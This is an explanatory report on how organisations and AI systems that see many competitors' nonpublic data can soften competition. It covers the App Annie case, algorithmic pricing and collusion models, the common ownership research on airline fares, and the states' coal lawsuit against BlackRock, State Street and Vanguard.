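# Risks from AI systems that can see into many competing companies at once

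## How seeing many companies at once can become power over them

App Annie sold data about the mobile-app industry. It gave app companies a free analytics tool called Connect in return for access to their confidential user data. The companies let it sell what it learned, provided it first aggregated and anonymised the figures. More than 100 investment firms, among others, subscribed to the resulting estimates, according to Kramer Levin's *In Echo of Expert Network Cases, SEC Reaches Securities Fraud Settlement*. In September 2021 App Annie and its co-founder agreed to pay more than $10 million to settle securities-fraud charges, the first that the US securities regulator had brought against a seller of this kind of data (SEC, 2021). The SEC alleged that from late 2014 to mid-2018 App Annie had used identifiable company figures to adjust its estimates, making them more valuable to trading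 firms, the Observer-Reporter reported.

App Annie held a vantage point, a position from which one organisation or AI system sees nonpublic data of many companies, including ones that compete with each other. Nonpublic data here means prices, costs, volumes, plans or customer records that a company does not publish. Asset managers, pricing-software vendors, logistics platforms, payment networks and AI providers also hold vantage points, usually because customers must hand over data to get the service. AI systems now work from some of these positions, but much of the evidence about what follows predates them, and App Annie itself relied on a statistical model.

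### Visibility, leverage and incentive

The holder of a vantage point needs visibility, leverage and incentive to do deliberate harm. Visibility covers whose data it sees, how detailed the data is and how fresh. Leverage is what it can change, such as a price, a ranking or a rival's access to a service. Incentive is what it gains by making the change. A national statistics office has plenty of visibility, since it collects confidential returns from whole industries, but it sets nobody's prices and earns nothing from the figures. App Annie had visibility and a clear incentive, because more accurate estimates sold better. It had little leverage over the app companies themselves, but it could change the information on which investors traded.

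A party can gain leverage over others solely from its position at the center of a network. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) compares a headquarters linked to each of its local managers with managers who deal only with one another. The headquarters can enforce a bargain by withholding access to the whole network, whereas a manager can withhold only what that manager owns. The paper is about relationships within a firm, but the same logic applies to a platform that a company's customers and suppliers all use.

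### Five routes to harm

Economists and courts have studied one route more than any other, which is softer competition among the observed companies. It often begins when competitors exchange nonpublic data, directly or through an intermediary. EU law can treat such an exchange as an infringement by itself. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) summarises case law under which a company that receives a rival's sensitive information and stays in the market is presumed to act on it, unless it publicly distances itself from the exchange or reports it.

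In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors coordinate through a shared third party instead of directly. The hub has traditionally been a supplier, distributor or trade association, but it can also be software. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes companies that feed data to the same algorithm and either receive recommendations based on the combined data or let the algorithm set their prices. US litigation over RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, concerned this kind of arrangement.

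Tacit collusion doesn't require a hub or an agreement. Rivals keep prices high because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. A view into many companies can still help sustain high prices by making cuts easier to spot. Shared owners might soften competition in another way, if managers start to give some weight to the profits of rivals that their shareholders also own.

The holder may also use the data to compete with the companies that supplied it. A marketplace that sells its own goods alongside those of independent merchants could see which products are growing in sales, and at what price, before deciding what to stock. Prices might fall at first. Later, merchants would stop taking risks because they expected the marketplace to collect the rewards, and this harm would be harder to measure.

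The holder can also sell the information to people who trade on it, as in the App Annie case. This harms the companies whose confidential information is sold and the investors on the other side of the trades, even if competition among the observed companies does not change.

Whoever controls a shared pool of data can put a company at a disadvantage by keeping it out. In June 2022 the European Commission issued a decision on Insurance Ireland, an association whose members pooled data on car-insurance claims. The pool helped members detect fraud, and they held 98 percent of the market, according to the European Union. An insurer outside such a pool pays fraudulent claims that its rivals would catch. A company that can see into many others could in principle exclude a whole country in the same way. For example, if most of a region's freight ran through one platform, the operator could slow or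 refuse service to that country's shippers. This is an inference from how networks work, and each real platform needs its own evidence.

Finally, many users may err together because they rely on one system. Ten lenders using the same credit model can misjudge the same borrowers on the same day, whereas with ten different models their mistakes would differ and some would cancel out. This too is reasoning, not a finding. Unlike the other routes, it requires no bad incentive, since the vendor may want the error fixed as much as anyone. The vendor's view across lenders could even help if it notices the pattern before any single lender can.

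### What the same data is good for

Pooled data also has many ordinary benefits. The Irish insurers' pool caught fraud that no insurer could have seen from its own files alone. The OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for competition authorities, lists other benefits. Companies that know total demand can match supply to it, so there are fewer shortages and smaller price spikes. Figures on demand trends and spare capacity make it less risky to build a plant. Banks that share data on operational risks make the financial system more stable. Better forecasts also reduce waste, such as half-empty lorries or stock in the wrong warehouse.

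These gains come from reducing uncertainty, but some of that uncertainty keeps rivals competing. The OECD gives the example of producers who have to guess at demand. Sometimes they guess too high and produce too much, so buyers get low prices. Better information can prevent this, making the industry more efficient but leaving its customers worse off. To some extent, companies can get the gains without weakening competition, because the usual benefits seldom require data that is specific to one company, highly detailed or about its future plans.

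### Why visibility helps companies collude

Suppose a few rivals keep their prices high and each earns C per period. A company that secretly undercuts the others earns more, D per period, for the k periods before they notice and respond. They then return to the competitive price, the price that results when each rival maximises only its own current profit. From then on, every company earns N per period, which is less than C. The discount factor, d, measures patience. A dollar next period is worth d dollars today.

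Keeping the price high for ever is worth C + dC + d²C + …, which sums to C/(1 − d). Undercutting brings D for k periods and N afterwards, which is worth [D(1 − d^k) + N·d^k]/(1 − d). A company therefore has no reason to undercut when C ≥ D(1 − d^k) + N·d^k. Rearranged, this is

d^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With C = 12, D = 18 and N = 8, the right-hand side is 6/10. If rivals notice a cut after one period, collusion holds for any d of at least 0.60. If they take four periods to notice, d must be at least the fourth root of 0.60, about 0.88.

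When d = 0.80, keeping the high price is worth 60 to each company. Undercutting is worth only 50 if rivals notice after one period, so no company does it, but about 69.5 if they need four periods, so the high price collapses. The companies, their profits and their patience are the same in both cases, so the different outcomes come entirely from the speed of detection, which a vantage point can increase.

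*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives a special case in which two companies split the market evenly and earn nothing after a price war, which gives a threshold of the k-th root of one half. The report uses this threshold to compare markets, and it is sensible to read the numbers above the same way. If a period is a week or a month, an ordinary interest rate puts d close to 1, and many real companies would pass either test. The condition also determines only whether a high price could last once companies had reached it together, not whether they would ever reach it.

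Speed matters, but a company that loses sales must also work out why. In another of the cases that Ivaldi and colleagues analyse, each of two sellers sees only its own sales, and in any period demand may vanish by bad luck. A seller with no customers cannot tell whether there is a slump or its rival is cheating. If it never retaliates, the rival can cheat without being punished, but if it retaliates every time, slumps will set off price wars that reduce the profits of colluding. When the probability of a slump is m, even the threat of a permanent price war sustains collusion only if d is at least 1/[2(1 − m)], which is 0.50 with no slumps and 0.625 when m is 0.2. Once slumps are more likely than not, collusion cannot be sustained however patient the sellers are. Someone who could see both sellers' figures could tell at once whether the cause was a slump or cheating.

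Some real markets fit this account. Denmark began publishing the actual transaction prices of individual ready-mixed concrete producers in three regions, hoping to increase competition. Average prices of the reported grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, and Denmark later dropped the requirement. The researchers who studied the episode, which the OECD recounts, concluded that publication had probably weakened price competition. In Norway, three grocery groups let "price hunters" collect and share one another's prices several times a day. The competition authority found that rivals could match any price cut within hours, which is an example of k shrinking in practice. An appeals tribunal upheld the authority's decision.

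A Spanish case shows how hard the harm can be to prove. Cigarette manufacturers received near-real-time sales data through a dominant wholesaler, and the competition authority found that this reduced uncertainty among them. The court rejected the case because the authority had not shown how the market would have developed without the data, and because some of the alleged effects had appeared even after access stopped.

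Companies may also deliberately publish information that makes them more visible. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2016) found that when illegal price-fixing became riskier, US companies began to give more detail about their customers, contracts and products in their financial reports. This detail could help rivals coordinate tacitly, although it also has legitimate uses.

### When secrecy serves a cartel better

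Some cartels have deliberately hidden members' individual sales figures from one another, even though transparency is usually thought to help collusion. In Italy, producers of isostatic graphite passed a calculator around the table so that each could secretly add its sales, and everyone saw only the total. The European copper-tube cartel started with a spreadsheet of each producer's deliveries by country, but from 1998 it used a statistical bureau that returned only aggregate figures. A wish to look lawful is a poor explanation for hiding the individual figures, because these cartels were secret and plainly illegal.

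*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) shows how more information can make a cartel harder to sustain. Information helps a cartel detect cheating and choose the most profitable price, but it also helps members decide where and when to cheat. The paper studies cartels that divide a market by territory or customer, with each member staying in its home market. It assumes that a company always notices when a rival enters its territory, needs no data from elsewhere to set its own price, and knows rivals' costs well enough to punish an intruder. Under these assumptions, extra data about other territories only helps members choose which ones to raid. Better information therefore either raises the discount factor (the weight members place on future profits) needed to sustain the cartel or leaves it unchanged.

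It is uncertain how often hiding members' data from one another helps a cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky find only a weak pattern among European cartels. Three of the four that relied heavily on coarse data also divided up home markets, compared with ten of twenty others. The four may have used coarse data simply because members were more willing to report their sales if rivals would not see them. In companion work, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that full transparency is best for collusion in some standard models of competition with linear demand. When members cannot reliably detect entry into their territory, an intermediate amount of information may be best for a cartel. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, does support the idea in a different setting. It studies a bidding ring that, when it feared defection, hid the planned winning bid from its designated losers so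 that they could not safely undercut it.

In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, a mediator sees every price and privately recommends a price to each of two companies. It has the first company alternate between high and low prices without telling the second which is coming. The second company never knows when entering the first's market would be profitable, so it stays out. The companies collude better because the mediator sees everything while they see almost nothing, and the arrangement would fail if both could see past prices. The proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, though one company can be far more patient if its rival's market is much larger. The example proves that the mechanism is possible but leaves open how much it matters in practice.

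This makes aggregation, the safeguard that App Annie promised its customers, seem less dependable. The OECD cites a model by the economists Awaya and Krishna in which companies can collude almost perfectly using only aggregate sales figures, if those figures let them infer enough about their rivals. Cutting off a company's access can also raise margins. This happened when one Australian petrol retailer lost access to a price-sharing platform that its rivals still used, because its lack of information effectively committed it to higher prices.

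### What AI changes

The clearest change is to k, because software can collect rivals' public prices at almost no cost and respond within minutes, so a secret price cut stays secret for less time. The OECD expects large language models to also turn regulatory filings, earnings calls and the trade press into usable intelligence about competitors. In experiments, pricing algorithms have also reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. However, if consumers send AI agents to bargain for them one to one, companies may see less of each other's offers than they do today.

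A larger change is in how much one organisation can do with what it sees. For decades, the standard view in economics was that it could not do very much. This view came from Friedrich Hayek, whose 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* argued against economists who thought a planning board could run an economy efficiently. The relevant facts, he wrote, are never "'given' to a single mind". They are scattered among people who know that a particular lorry is returning half empty or that a particular warehouse has surplus stock. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words and soon goes out of date. Even if it could all reach the centre, no one there could take it in. On this view, an organisation that could see across a whole industry would have little control over it, despite having a lot of data.

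Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask how much of the argument still holds once AI is powerful enough. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, each of whom works with an asset such as a café. The parties decide who will own the assets, then invest effort that no contract can specify, then divide the proceeds according to how much each would add to the groups that could form. The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both assets together. The autonomy parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the effort's value that the manager could obtain alone.

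When headquarters owns everything, the manager's incentive contains a term λ/6. When managers own their assets, that term becomes 1/6 + α/2, because the manager can leave with a working café. The rest of the incentive is the same either way. Centralisation therefore produces more in total if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.5, coordination must multiply the value of effort by more than 2.5, and if α is zero, any gain from coordination is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because headquarters also invests more when it owns the assets.

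Hayek's objection amounts to a restriction on transferring local knowledge. If the manager cannot pass this knowledge on, headquarters can own the café but cannot run it without the manager, so the gains from coordination disappear and local ownership works better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI loosens this restriction by digitising records, extracting unspoken know-how from transcripts and sensor data, and finding patterns that no person had noticed. Walmart's central systems may now hold more information about a shop's customers than the shopkeeper does.

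The model accounts separately for how much a single mind can process. If there are N local assets and headquarters can process only K of them, the condition becomes λ > (N/K)·[1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]. With ten assets and α at 0.2, λ must exceed 6.2 if headquarters can handle two assets, but only 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI raises K, which lowers the λ required.

The same paper lists forces that work against centralisation. Some knowledge is hard to codify, especially rare cases and signals that a person on the spot sees or hears. Messages take time, so a trading system or a Mars rover must act before a distant controller could answer. Contracts between machines will have gaps, as contracts between people do, and some local discretion has to fill them. Law can also forbid centralisation through merger control, privacy rules or required human oversight, and people may prefer a human judge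 or doctor even if that is less efficient. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical obstacles to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, but the legal ones depend on political choice.

The model measures the total value that the parties create together, and it assumes the managers are colleagues. If the two cafés were competitors and the headquarters were their shared software vendor, some of the gain from coordination could come from customers, through higher coffee prices. The model does not distinguish that gain from a real saving. It does give a reason to expect that AI will make central control of many businesses easier and more profitable, which would give whoever can see into all of them more leverage and a stronger incentive to use it.

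## Common ownership: do shared shareholders soften competition?

Large asset managers own shares in most big listed companies, including direct rivals. They also regularly talk to the managers, so they have a view across competitors as well as votes in each company. Economists call it common ownership when the same investors hold sizeable stakes in competing companies. According to the common ownership hypothesis, managers pay attention to what else their shareholders own, and so compete less hard against companies in the same portfolios. This wouldn't require anyone to exchange data or reach an agreement.

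Suppose a fare cut would earn one airline $1 million and cost its rival $3 million, because the rival would lose passengers and have to lower its own fares. A shareholder who owns only the first airline would want the cut, but one with equal stakes in both would not, because the two airlines together would lose $2 million.

In *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, Tecu (2021) says the argument that common ownership softens competition rests on three assumptions: softer competition raises the competitors' profits, owners care about the value of their whole portfolio, and companies consider their owners' interests when deciding how to compete. Most of the dispute is about what large investors want and whether managers act on it.

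### Profit weights

Economists usually assume that a company maximises its own profit. The common ownership hypothesis assumes that it instead maximises a weighted sum of its shareholders' profits. A shareholder's profit is the sum, across all companies, of each company's profit multiplied by the fraction of that company the shareholder owns. Each shareholder's weight is their influence over the company making the decision, which economists call the control share.

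Collecting the terms for each company, and dividing by the coefficient on company i's own profit, gives a simpler form. Company i maximises its own profit plus κᵢⱼ times the profit of each rival j, where

κᵢⱼ = Σ γᵢₒ βⱼₒ / Σ γᵢₒ βᵢₒ.

Both sums run over all shareholders o, where βⱼₒ is the fraction of company j that shareholder o owns and γᵢₒ is o's control share in company i. The profit weight κᵢⱼ is how much company i values a dollar of j's profit relative to a dollar of its own. Company i ignores j's profit if the weight is 0 and behaves as if the two had merged if it is 1. The airline above would cut its fare only if its weight on the rival's profit were below one third.

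Now take two rivals and a fund that holds 10 percent of each. A founder holds 20 percent of the first company and nothing in the second, and all the other shareholders are tiny. Most studies assume that control is proportional to ownership, and on that assumption the first company's weight on the second is

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2.

If the founder sells to thousands of small investors, the 0.20² disappears from the denominator and the weight the first company puts on the second becomes 0.01/0.01, or 1. The formula now treats the two companies as fully merged, even though the fund still owns only 10 percent of each. Small shareholders barely count because the square of a tiny stake is close to zero. The second company never had a founder, so it puts a weight of 1 on the first whether or not the first company's founder sells.

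The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption about control. If the founder stays but influence grows with the square of a stake, the first company's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.11. If the fund never uses its influence, the weight is zero. Researchers can look up who owns a company's shares but have to assume who controls it. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, measure control by how often a shareholder's votes could decide an election, which gives an owner of 51 percent complete control.

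The American pharmacy chains CVS and Walgreens are a real example. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) lists their largest shareholders in mid-2016. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street held large stakes in both, but Stefano Pessina held 13 percent of Walgreens. If we count only the listed holders and assume that control is proportional to shareholding, Walgreens's weight on CVS's profits is about 0.3, and CVS's weight on Walgreens's profits is about two thirds. Without Pessina, Walgreens's weight would be close to 1.

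### A concentration index that counts shareholders

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal companies score 5,000. The modified index, or MHHI, adds a term for every pair of companies:

MHHI = HHI + Σ κᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the market shares of two different companies. Economists call the added part the MHHI delta. If the two companies in the worked example split their market evenly, the delta is 0.2 × 2,500 + 1 × 2,500 = 3,000, for a total of 8,000. Without the founder, the total is 10,000.

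By comparison, US guidelines since 2023 presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. This is one reason the hypothesis alarmed antitrust scholars. But the MHHI has a clear economic meaning in only one model of competition, in which companies choose how much to produce, and it depends on uncertain assumptions about who controls each company.

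### How far the weights have risen

In *Common Ownership in America*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) used quarterly filings by institutional investors to calculate profit weights for pairs of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Assuming proportional control, they found that the average weight rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. Most of these pairs do not compete with each other, so the increase reflects a change in share ownership, not in competition.

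Backus and colleagues attribute most of the rise in the average weight to indexing, the practice of holding shares in roughly the same proportions as the whole market. The growth of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the "Big Three" asset managers, explains less of it. Their combined stake in the average S&P 500 company grew from about 6 percent in 2000 to 21 percent in 2017, but the average weight had already reached 0.5 by 1999. In the study's simulation, splitting BlackRock and Vanguard into two companies each would have lowered the 2017 average weight only from about 0.7 to 0.62, and removing all their influence over management would have lowered it to about 0.46.

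The same calculation also produces results that are hard to believe. If a fund owns 1 percent of one company and 2 percent of another, and every other shareholder is tiny, the first company puts a weight of 2 on the second company's profits. It would then gain by handing over its own profits to the second. By 2017 the formula implied that more than a tenth of S&P 500 companies were doing something like this, which Backus and colleagues call implausibly strong. They explain the result by suggesting that the people who run a company probably don't fully adopt its investors' interests.

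They also modeled how the rising weights would affect prices in a hypothetical industry of eight equal companies. The ratio of price to cost would climb from 1.21 to 1.56, similar to the rise other economists had estimated across the US economy. But the timing doesn't match, because the estimated rise began in the 1980s and most of the predicted rise came after 2010. The prediction also changes a lot if the market includes a single competitor without diversified owners. Between 1980 and 2017, profits would rise by about 70 percent with such a competitor and more than triple without one.

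### Airline fares

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu were the first to test the hypothesis on prices, using US air fares. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2017), the working-paper version of their 2018 article, used a 10 percent sample of domestic tickets from 2001 to 2014 and treated each pair of airports as a separate market. It matched the tickets with quarterly data on the airlines' shareholders, ignoring stakes below 0.5 percent. By 2014 common ownership added about 2,500 points to the concentration index of the average route.

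Airlines have different owners and fly different routes, so a change in one airline's shareholders affects some routes and not others. Azar and colleagues could therefore compare each airline with itself on the same route over time, while accounting for changes that affected all routes, such as a recession. They also controlled for the ordinary HHI, the presence of low-cost carriers and the effect of fuel prices on longer flights. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than if the airlines had separate owners. For comparison, the industry's net profit margin in 2015 was 4 percent. Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose, which suggests that investors were not just buying airlines whose routes were about to become popular.

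Azar and colleagues ran a second test using BlackRock's 2009 agreement to buy Barclays Global Investors, another asset manager, for $13.5 billion. Airline shares were a small part of either portfolio, so fares are unlikely to have motivated the deal. The researchers calculated how much the concentration index on each route would have risen if the two portfolios had already been combined. They then compared the third of routes with the largest increases to the third with the smallest. Fares in the two groups had followed similar trends before the announcement, but afterwards they rose more on the routes where common ownership had increased most.

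Azar and colleagues concluded from this test that common ownership as a whole raised fares by 10 to 12 percent, and that the merger raised them by about half a percent. The smaller figure is safer to rely on because the merger added 91 points to the average route's index, and no more than 281 to any route, whereas the larger estimate assumes that the same relationship holds for an increase of more than 2,000. Several airlines also merged in the years around the deal, and American Airlines went bankrupt. The study controls for these events, but they still make its results less certain.

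### The objection about market shares

The MHHI depends on market shares as well as shareholdings, and market shares respond to prices. Suppose two airlines each put a weight of 0.5 on the other's profits. If they split a route evenly, the MHHI delta is 2,500. If one of them cuts its fares and takes 70 percent of the passengers, the delta falls to 2,100. Fares and the delta have both fallen with no change in shareholdings. A correlation between the two could therefore arise without any influence from shareholders.

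Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tried to separate the delta's two components, market shares and ownership. When they rebuilt the delta with real market shares and artificial ownership data, it still had a strong positive correlation with fares. When they used real ownership data and artificial market shares, they found no significant correlation. They concluded that the original result was probably spurious.

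Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022) replied in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry"* that the second of these tests had a mechanical fault in how it handled airlines entering and leaving routes. When an airline left a route, Dennis and colleagues set its market share to zero but kept the other airlines' shares at their old levels, so the total no longer came to 100 percent. If one of four equal airlines with weights of 0.5 on one another leaves, the delta, which was meant to change only with ownership, drops from 3,750 to 1,875, even though the remaining airlines have the same shareholders as before.

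In their reply, Azar and colleagues then follow only the airlines present in two consecutive quarters and add up the changes in those airlines' profit weights. By this measure, increases in common ownership are associated with higher fares. Azar and colleagues accept that market shares biased their original estimates, but conclude that the bias made the effect look too small.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat bankruptcies. At least one major airline was operating in bankruptcy in half of the quarters studied, and the original study assumed that shareholders kept full control of it. When Dennis and colleagues assumed instead that shareholders lost either their control or their claim on profits, the correlation with fares became much weaker. Tecu answers that the correlation becomes stronger if the bankruptcy periods are left out. Control of a bankrupt airline also passes to its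 lenders, who probably include some of the same institutions. Neither side can observe control directly, so both rely on assumptions about it.

Other researchers have avoided the index by building structural models. They estimate how customers choose and what it costs to serve them, then test which goal for the companies best explains the prices. Park and Seo (2019) used such a model for airlines and got results consistent with the original study, according to a review by Ederer and Tecu (2025), in *Common Ownership*. Azar and Ribeiro (2022) also found an effect, but a much smaller one than full profit weights would imply. In a model by Ruiz-Pérez (2019), the weights influence which routes airlines enter, but each airline then sets fares to maximise only its own profit.

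Ederer and Tecu are not neutral reviewers, because Tecu co-wrote the original airline study and Ederer co-wrote an important study of managers' pay. Their review also focuses on research that finds harm.

### Investors who own the whole economy

An index fund owns airlines, but it also owns most other industries. In the model that Azar and Vives use, an industry that expands makes its own products relatively cheaper and everyone else's relatively more valuable. An investor in the other industries gains from this. The markup, meaning the share of the price that exceeds cost, is

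(1/θ)(1 − S)[s + (1 − s)λ₁ − λ₂].

Here s is the company's share of its market, S is the industry's share of the economy, and θ measures how readily consumers switch between industries. λ₁ is the company's average profit weight on its rivals, and λ₂ is its average weight on companies in other industries. For an airline with a quarter of its market, if both weights rise by 0.1 and market shares stay the same, the bracket changes by 0.075 − 0.1 = −0.025, so the markup falls.

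US air fares fit this pattern. Azar and Vives find that fares rise with common ownership among airlines and fall with common ownership across industries. The net effect is to raise fares on some routes and lower them on others. Overall, they associate the Big Three with lower fares and other common owners with higher ones, although the Big Three result is not statistically significant in every version of the test. Their findings substantially revise the original study, which Azar co-wrote, and weaken the case for capping the holdings of index funds in particular.

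### Evidence from other industries

A separate study of breakfast cereal by Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson found less support for the idea that shared shareholders soften competition. Using a structural model, they found that cereal prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profits than with companies giving rivals' profits the full weight implied by common ownership. Ederer and Tecu point out that the study could not rule out smaller positive weights.

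In banking, the studies conflict. Azar, Raina and Schmalz found that banks with more owners in common paid lower interest on deposits, but Grundl and Gramlich found no significant correlation.

Common owners may matter more when a company is deciding whether to enter a market. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol (2025) studied drugs that were losing legal protection, which lets makers of cheap generic copies compete with the brand. Greater common ownership led to significantly less generic entry. Xie and Gerakos (2020) found that common ownership also made brand and generic companies more likely to settle disputes over the brand's patent. This evidence seems more plausible than the evidence on fares, because an owner can more easily influence a single decision to stay out of a market than thousands of daily prices.

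Comparisons across many industries have mostly found no sign that common ownership softens competition. Koch, Panayides and Thomas, for example, found no robust link between common ownership and profitability, prices or other measures of competition. Ederer and Tecu object that such comparisons rely on a method most economists have abandoned because industries differ in too many other ways. They prefer a study by Boller and Scott Morton (2020), which used share prices. It found that when a company joined the S&P 500, and so came to share more owners with its rivals, investors seemed to expect higher profits.

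Antitrust lawsuits show no clear link either. Masulis's *Does Common Ownership Raise Antitrust Concerns?* reports that companies with more common owners were no more likely to face suits from the government or consumers. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, since a company that competes less hard because of who owns it may not have made an illegal agreement that anyone could sue over.

The newest study, *Common Ownership and Perceived Competition Networks* (Tian, 2026), used Google's AI model Gemini to help collect the rivals that US companies named in their annual reports from 1995 to 2023. A company was more likely to drop a rival from its list when the two had more owners in common, and this also held when the overlap came from a merger between investors. The two companies' products then tended to become less alike. These findings could mean softer competition, but they don't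 measure prices.

### How owners could influence managers

Shareholders elect directors, though they don't vote on decisions such as air fares. At the chemical company DuPont, the Big Three voted against the activist investor Nelson Peltz, who reportedly wanted faster revenue growth. Ederer and Tecu suggest that this growth would have come at the expense of rivals that the Big Three also owned. The vote is consistent with the hypothesis that shared shareholders soften competition, but investors can reject an activist for many other reasons.

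Large investors also meet managers privately. BlackRock reported engaging with more than 2,500 companies in 2023. Critics doubt that managers reveal detailed competitive plans at such meetings, and antitrust law discourages investors from openly urging collusion. Tecu replies that a general reminder about "discipline" may be enough to soften competition.

Common ownership may also soften competition through managers' pay. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) reason that a manager whose wealth depends heavily on results will work to cut costs, and a company with lower costs can charge less and take customers from rivals. Shareholders who also own those rivals therefore have less reason to insist on such pay. In the paper's data, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of common ownership was associated with a 10.5 percent drop in how strongly a chief executive's wealth depended on performance.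 A similar pattern appeared when a company's competitors joined the S&P 500, which makes coincidence less likely. On this account, the owners only have to approve pay that depends less on performance, and prices may rise because costs are higher.

Hemphill and Kahan, among other scholars, argue on conceptual grounds that common ownership should have no measurable effect. Critics of the hypothesis that it softens competition point out that fund managers keep only a small part of any gain, since most goes to their clients, and that shareholders with different portfolios want different things. Tecu concedes that weak incentives may make fund managers neglect oversight, but argues that neglect also leaves companies under less pressure to compete. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because both active and passive investors would then count as evidence for it.

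### Where nonpublic data would matter

An investor needs no nonpublic data for the ways it could soften competition through voting, pay or neglect. It needs to know only what it owns, and managers can look up their largest shareholders in public filings. Private meetings can also work without such data if the investor offers only general encouragement.

Directors who sit on the boards of two competitors see the confidential plans of both. US law generally forbids this, yet 16 percent of S&P 1500 companies shared a director with another company in the same narrow industry category in 2016. The evidence on whether common owners encourage shared directors is contradictory. Ederer and Tecu cite two studies that find more shared directors where common ownership is higher, while Masulis reports fewer.

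An investor would most need nonpublic data to organise a cartel, because it would have to know who was cheating. Common ownership can make a cartel more or less stable. A company that cares about its rivals' profits gains less from undercutting them, which helps the cartel. But it also competes less hard after the cartel breaks down, so the punishment for cheating is milder. In the earlier example, where collusion required a discount factor of 0.60, raising the profit after a breakdown from 8 to 10 increases the required discount factor to 0.75.

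The airline data end in 2014, and none of these studies tests what happens when an investor uses AI to analyse what it learns from companies. Asset managers could learn more from private meetings by using AI to combine notes from thousands of them, but that is an inference from what the technology can do.

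## The coal lawsuit against BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard

In November 2024, Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard. They allege that the three asset managers used their stakes in competing coal companies to make those companies produce less, and that this raised coal prices and then electricity bills. The alleged conduct does not involve AI. Economists studying common ownership have had to infer influence from prices and shareholdings, but the states cite particular votes, meetings and public pledges.

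### What the states allege

Thirteen states were plaintiffs by January 2025. Their case concerns nine publicly traded US coal producers, including Peabody Energy and Arch Resources. The three managers together held 25 to 34 percent of each of seven producers and about 8 and 11 percent of the other two, according to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas.

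The states say the pressure began with climate groups. In 2020 BlackRock and State Street joined Climate Action 100+, whose members press large emitters to cut emissions. In 2021 all three firms joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, which aimed for net-zero emissions by 2050 across all its members' investments. Vanguard also said publicly that meeting the Paris climate targets would require companies to reduce thermal coal production. BlackRock and State Street voted against some coal companies' directors, citing poor climate disclosure. Vanguard points out that the states don't accuse it of voting against directors for this reason, but it did report meeting the managers of at least four of the coal companies.

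The evidence of harm covers 2019 to 2022. The price of coal from the South Powder River Basin, a large mining region, rose 21.2 percent, while the publicly traded companies mining there cut output 18.2 percent. Privately held companies there raised output 6.1 percent. The price of thermal coal as a whole, the kind that power stations burn, rose 25.5 percent, and the publicly traded companies' output of it fell 19.2 percent.

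A cut of this size could be profitable. A company that sold 18.2 percent less coal at a price 21.2 percent higher would keep about 99 percent of its revenue (0.818 × 1.212) and have less coal to mine. This estimate is rough because coal companies sell much of their output under contracts agreed earlier.

### Buying shares that lessen competition

One of the states' two legal theories rests on section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law. It forbids anyone to acquire any part of a company's stock if the purchase, or using the stock "by voting or otherwise", may substantially lessen competition. A purchase can break the law even if it doesn't give the buyer control. In 1957 the Supreme Court found that DuPont had broken it with a 23 percent stake in General Motors. An investor can also break it years after buying the shares, because courts treat holding them as part of the acquisition.

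Section 7 exempts investors who buy shares solely for investment and do not use them to substantially lessen competition or attempt to do so. An index fund that owns coal shares because they are in the index would seem to meet the first condition, but it would lose the exemption if it used its votes to hold down coal output. A fund that softens competition only by neglecting its companies would probably keep the exemption, because it has not used its shares to lessen competition.

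### An agreement among the investors

The other theory rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Here the states must show that the three managers agreed with one another. They allege one agreement to press the coal companies to cut output and another to make them disclose how much coal they planned to produce.

The alleged disclosure scheme is a form of information exchange. Investors asked coal producers to report the emissions their coal would cause when burned. According to the states, a rival could use those figures to work out a producer's planned output. This resembles the Danish concrete case, in which publishing prices made competitors more visible to one another. The managers' alleged leverage came from owning shares, and they would have needed no private information about the companies because the disclosures were meant for the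 whole market.

### The federal government takes the states' side

Two federal agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), backed the states in May 2025 with a statement of interest, a brief giving the government's view of a case between other parties. The agencies argued that the exemption protects most index investing, but not investors who use shares in competitors to encourage output cuts across a market. They said asset managers could still discuss good governance with directors.

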